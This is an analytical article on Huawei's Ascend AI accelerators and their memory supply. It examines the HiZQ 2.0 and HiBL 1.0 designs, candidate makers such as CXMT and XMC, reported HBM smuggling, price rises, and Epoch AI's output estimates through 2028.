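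The 64 channels have 64 data lines each, for a total of 4,096. HBM4 has the same channel width but half as many channels. The title gives no speed, so the bandwidth is unknown. At ISSCC, Samsung will present an HBM4E stack that runs at 17 Gb/s per line, as Yicai Global also reports. With HBM4's 2,048 lines, that stack would provide about 4.4 TB/s, more than the 950DT gets from four stacks. Huawei's design would need 8.5 Gb/s per line to match Samsung's stack.

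The controllers may matter as much as the width. A memory controller schedules reads and writes and normally sits on the processor. Moving it into the stack frees space on the compute die and could let one compute die work with several kinds of memory, which Huawei needs for the 950PR and 950DT.

Even so, the paper probably does not describe the HiZQ 2.0 in today's 950DT. If one of the five layers holds the controllers and the other four are 3 GB memory dies, the stack would hold 12 GB. Each of the 950DT's stacks holds 24 or 36 GB. To reach 36 GB, Huawei would need dies with three times the capacity, or would have to replace each stack with several of these shorter ones.

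Any link between the design and the Ascend memories is unclear, as 王 also notes. Bloomberg's report on the paper did not establish how close the design is to commercial production, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). In an August 2026 article cited by 王, SK Hynix expects hybrid bonding to reach large-scale use in HBM with HBM4E or HBM5. If Huawei's design reached production soon, it would be among the first of its kind.

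### What "in-house" and "HBM" mean here

Xu called the two memories "proprietary", and press reports often call them in-house, but neither word means that Huawei manufactures them. A company can design a memory, or only part of one, and pay another to make it. Nvidia, for example, is developing custom base dies for its future HBM but buys its memory from outside suppliers. Tom's Hardware called HiBL 1.0 in-house and said in the same sentence that its supplier was unknown. Huawei's share of the work could range from writing the specification to designing every die in the stack.

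Strictly, "HBM" means memory that follows the standard set by JEDEC, the industry body for memory, but the term can also mean any stacked DRAM with a wide interface. HiZQ 2.0 fits the looser sense, and HiBL 1.0 may fit neither. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* calls both memories "HBM-like", which is a safer description than Huawei's.

Whether HiZQ 2.0 follows the standard also affects where Huawei can get it. With a standard interface, the 950DT could use HBM3E from any manufacturer, including smuggled stacks. Epoch AI assumes this when it estimates that smuggled HBM will supply 80,000 950DTs in 2026. If the interface is Huawei's own, those stacks will not work in the 950DT, and Huawei will depend entirely on manufacturers willing to make a memory for one customer.

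## Who makes the memory, and how much

Huawei has sold chips with its own memory since March 2026 without saying who manufactures the memory. It did not respond to Reuters' request for comment that September for *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) still described the source as unnamed and noted that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. The candidates below come from press reports, most of them anonymously sourced, and from analysts' models.

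### CXMT

CXMT is the leading candidate to make both memories. Epoch AI suggests CXMT for HiBL 1.0 because it was already making plenty of LPDDR in early 2026, but cites no contract or delivery.

CXMT gave Huawei and its partners samples of HBM3 made on a 16 nm process, according to Han and Li's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* cited a Korean report of the same samples and of a plan for mass production that year.

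Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed orders for mass production. In June, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) said that CXMT was still struggling to supply eight-die HBM3 stacks reliably and might skip HBM3 for HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* then reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. On 28 October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that limited production would begin within two months.

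Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. From the same number of wafers, with dies of the same size, CXMT would get 29–43% as much usable memory as SK Hynix. Wang and colleagues had modelled a similar yield for eight-die HBM3. They assumed that 35% of dies would pass wafer testing and 70% of the output would survive stacking and packaging, for a combined yield of about 25%. They expected twelve-die stacks to do worse.

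In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 than to SK Hynix's own HBM3E, one of Reuters' sources said. CXMT's memory will probably also cost more than comparable foreign memory.

CXMT has a financial reason to expand HBM production slowly. According to Wang and colleagues, a wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM, and at 2026 prices it earns a much higher margin. DDR and LPDDR brought in about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025. The company's listing prospectus allocates 29.5 billion yuan of planned spending but does not mention HBM. A company exposed to US sanctions might prefer not to advertise such a project, but the prospectus does not support forecasts of a rapid expansion.

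### Other candidates

Press reports in 2024 named XMC as Huawei's partner in developing HBM, but both companies denied it. *Huawei To Establish HBM Production Lines By 2026* also describes a collaboration with a subsidiary of YMTC, a description that fits XMC. Tom's Hardware reports that XMC started work on HBM packaging around 2024 and bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month. However, XMC has to get the DRAM dies from another company, and CXMT is the obvious domestic source. XMC could therefore be stacking HiZQ 2.0, but it is unlikely to be making all of it. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that YMTC has considered producing DRAM itself.

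In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) reported that Huawei was working with the Chinese government and SwaySure, a state-controlled memory maker in Shenzhen, to build a DRAM plant in the city. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats a broader claim, which Huawei denies, that the company controls at least 11 chip plants through state-owned fronts. It interprets the DRAM project as an attempt to secure Huawei's own supply of HBM.

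Even if the Shenzhen project is real, it does not explain the memory in today's chips, because Huawei was already selling the 950PR when the reports described a plant still to be built. Открытые системы's *Huawei выходит на рынок памяти DRAM* (2026), citing insiders, gives the process as 28 nm, which is old, and the capacity as up to 140,000 wafers a month. That would be more than half of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025, but 28 nm dies would need far more area than CXMT's to hold the same amount of data.

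Earlier reports of a consortium to make HBM2 named Fujian Jinhua, another DRAM maker. HBM2 is older than the HBM2E in Huawei's stockpile, and four stacks of it would fall far short of 4 TB/s.

Sources also mention two packaging companies, Tongfu Microelectronics and JCET. Wang and colleagues say CXMT has worked closely with Tongfu for some time. JCET showed an HBM3E packaging design with 960 GB/s per stack at the Semicon China trade show in 2026. Four of those stacks would provide 3.84 TB/s, close to the 950DT's 4 TB/s, but so would four stacks of many other HBM3E designs. Wccftech says JCET can't manufacture the product itself and would have to outsource it.

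### Whether HiZQ 2.0 is CXMT's HBM

Tom's Hardware was surprised that Huawei had received HBM3 samples from CXMT, since Huawei had said it would use its own types of memory in the Ascend 950. One explanation, which fits the specifications, is that HiZQ 2.0 is CXMT's standard HBM under a Huawei name. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, standard HBM3E comes in stacks of 24 GB and 36 GB, the same sizes as those in the two versions of the 950DT, and its top speed of 1.2 TB/s per stack is more than the 950DT needs.

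The timing fits CXMT less well. A cluster of 950DTs was running in September 2026, the same month Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT's HBM3E had reached risk production, a trial stage before mass production. CXMT's older HBM3 would have been available sooner, but the standard version is too slow.

CXMT could also be making a custom memory to Huawei's design. Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to have custom HBM that does not follow the JEDEC standard, which would let them make up for slower memory. CXMT would then be making both HiZQ 2.0 and, as a separate product, the HBM3E it is offering to Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. Yicai Global reports that the ISSCC chip conference programme lists Huawei and CXMT as separate developers, but that does not establish who manufactures Huawei's designs.

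Huawei has told some customers that the next-generation Ascend 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a report by The Information cited in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). If that is right, and the 960DT also uses HiZQ as ServerNews says, then HiZQ probably has a standard interface, and some of the HiZQ in today's 950DTs could be Korean too. But Huawei may have changed the interface between the two generations, or one of the reports may be wrong.

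A teardown of a 950DT could distinguish between these possibilities. Markings on the dies would probably identify their manufacturer. If each stack had 1,024 data lines and standard dimensions, HiZQ would be ordinary HBM with a new name. A wider interface, or memory controllers inside the stack like those in Huawei's ISSCC paper, would suggest a Huawei design.

### Smuggled memory in 2026

Stan also reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find HBM themselves. One smuggler described by The Information owns a company whose processors are too slow for use in a data centre. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix stacks to these processors, because US rules restrict such packages based on the processor. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the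 processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000 at that price.

Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. Neither statement rules out resale by others. The Information could not establish how much memory gets through, and TechRadar, quoted by Stan, criticised The Information's report for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes or seizures. Wang and colleagues, citing their own industry contacts, describe a similar method, so the evidence that the practice exists is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of its size.

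### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It reached this figure by adding up the number of chips that each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile of foreign HBM2E | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
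| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 950PRs, a figure taken from Huawei's reported shipment plan, so half of the total is a target. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but the two figures would tend to match because both draw on Huawei's own plans.

**430,000 910Cs.** Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of China's 13 million stockpiled stacks and that 20% of the memory is lost in packaging. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 of the older Ascend 910B, with the equivalent of four 16 GB stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs with eight. The calculation is:

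- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
- Already used: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks
- Left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks
- 910Cs they can support: 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000

The other 150,000 come from smuggling in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put that memory into 910Cs the same year, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. That assumption is doubtful, because Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, and the 910C, which was built for HBM2E, normally cannot use either.

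Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM uses wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Since 30,000 is a year-end rate, the average for the year is much lower. Epoch AI also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, so wafers started after July don't count towards 2026. These two adjustments reduce the estimate by a factor of four.

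Epoch AI then assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM, and that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. The 75% is based on a guess about how much Huawei's rivals will get. At 50%, the estimate would fall to about 170,000 chips. The assumption of 96 GB per chip matters about as much, since the same amount of memory would equip only 160,000 chips with 144 GB each.

Even 240,000 looks high given the later reports. That many chips would need 960,000 working stacks, not counting any lost in packaging, from wafers started by the end of July. In June CXMT was still having trouble with HBM3, and in late November Downing saw no Chinese manufacturer producing HBM in volume. CXMT could have been making a custom memory for Huawei out of public view. If it wasn't, Huawei probably made fewer 950DTs in 2026 or used more foreign memory in them.

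Epoch AI's estimate includes 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM, a part it calls highly speculative. Epoch looks at the monthly revenues of CoAsia and Faraday, the two distributors in the scheme that Patel and colleagues described, and treats any unusual increase as smuggling. It converts the money into memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80% of the result to Huawei.

The Shenzhen broker's price is far higher, at $4,000 for a stack of 24 or 36 GB, or $111–167 per gigabyte. If the distributors had charged that much, their extra revenue would represent only about a tenth as much memory, enough for roughly 7,000 to 11,000 chips. They probably charged less, since the broker's price includes the smugglers' margins and the cost of broken stacks. Epoch AI's method also misses any smuggling that went through other companies.

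### Price rises as a sign of scarcity

Prices support the view that HBM was scarce. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card by 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Older products had also become more expensive since the start of the year:

- Ascend 950PR: from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000
- Ascend 910C: from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000

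Cambricon reportedly raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20–30%, and two smaller rivals, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar increases. Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM, which Chinese companies were buying on the grey market at several times the price paid abroad. The companies did not confirm the increases, and Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had issued no news of a price rise and warned investors against rumours, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*.

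HBM alone cannot explain the price increases, because the 950PR's price rose by a third, while that of the 910C, which certainly uses HBM, rose by only about a fifth. If HiBL 1.0 is closer to LPDDR, the 950PR's increase could reflect the shortage of ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's average selling price rose by about 57% in the first quarter of 2026. Strong demand for AI chips would also push up their prices, regardless of memory costs.

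At the $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumed, the 950DT matched Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar. At the new price of $37,000, it provides about 0.11 GB/s per dollar, roughly half as much as a B300 at $40,000.

### Output to 2028

For 2027 and 2028, Epoch AI models what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will start 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. SemiAnalysis bases this forecast partly on the assumption that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM. Epoch AI lowers Huawei's assumed share of the output to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028 because it expects other Chinese chip designers to compete for the memory.

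To compare companies, Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. A 950DT counts as about half an H100, so the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 equal about 120,000 H100s. By 2028, the figure rises to just under 1 million, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, rising from 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

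Huawei's computing power remains a small percentage of Nvidia's even though the memory gap narrows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of HBM grows from about 3 times to 9 times.

Other commentators are more hopeful. 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈* (2026), a summary of a Chinese research note, calls Huawei's HBM a substantive breakthrough that does not need advanced lithography. It points out that the 960DT's planned bandwidth exceeds that of Nvidia's B300. It also links the five-wafer design from the ISSCC paper to the Ascend chips, which Huawei has not confirmed. In January, Tom's Hardware had little doubt that CXMT and XMC could start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026 or 2027, but thought they might need years to meet Chinese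 demand.

Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. The research note is about the bandwidth of a single chip, which Huawei can raise through better bonding and wider interfaces. Epoch AI looks at total output, which also depends on how many wafers CXMT starts and how many good dies it gets from them. A better bonding method could improve the yield of finished stacks, but it would not increase the supply of DRAM.

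More generous assumptions about yield and allocation would increase Huawei's supply but still leave it far behind Nvidia. Raising CXMT's yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70% would multiply its output by 2.8. If Huawei also received all of CXMT's HBM in 2028 instead of 65%, its total supply would be about four times as large, enough for roughly 4% of Nvidia's output. The real gain would be smaller, because Epoch AI already assumes some improvement in yields by then. A much larger increase would require far more wafers. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei's output that year would be 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.
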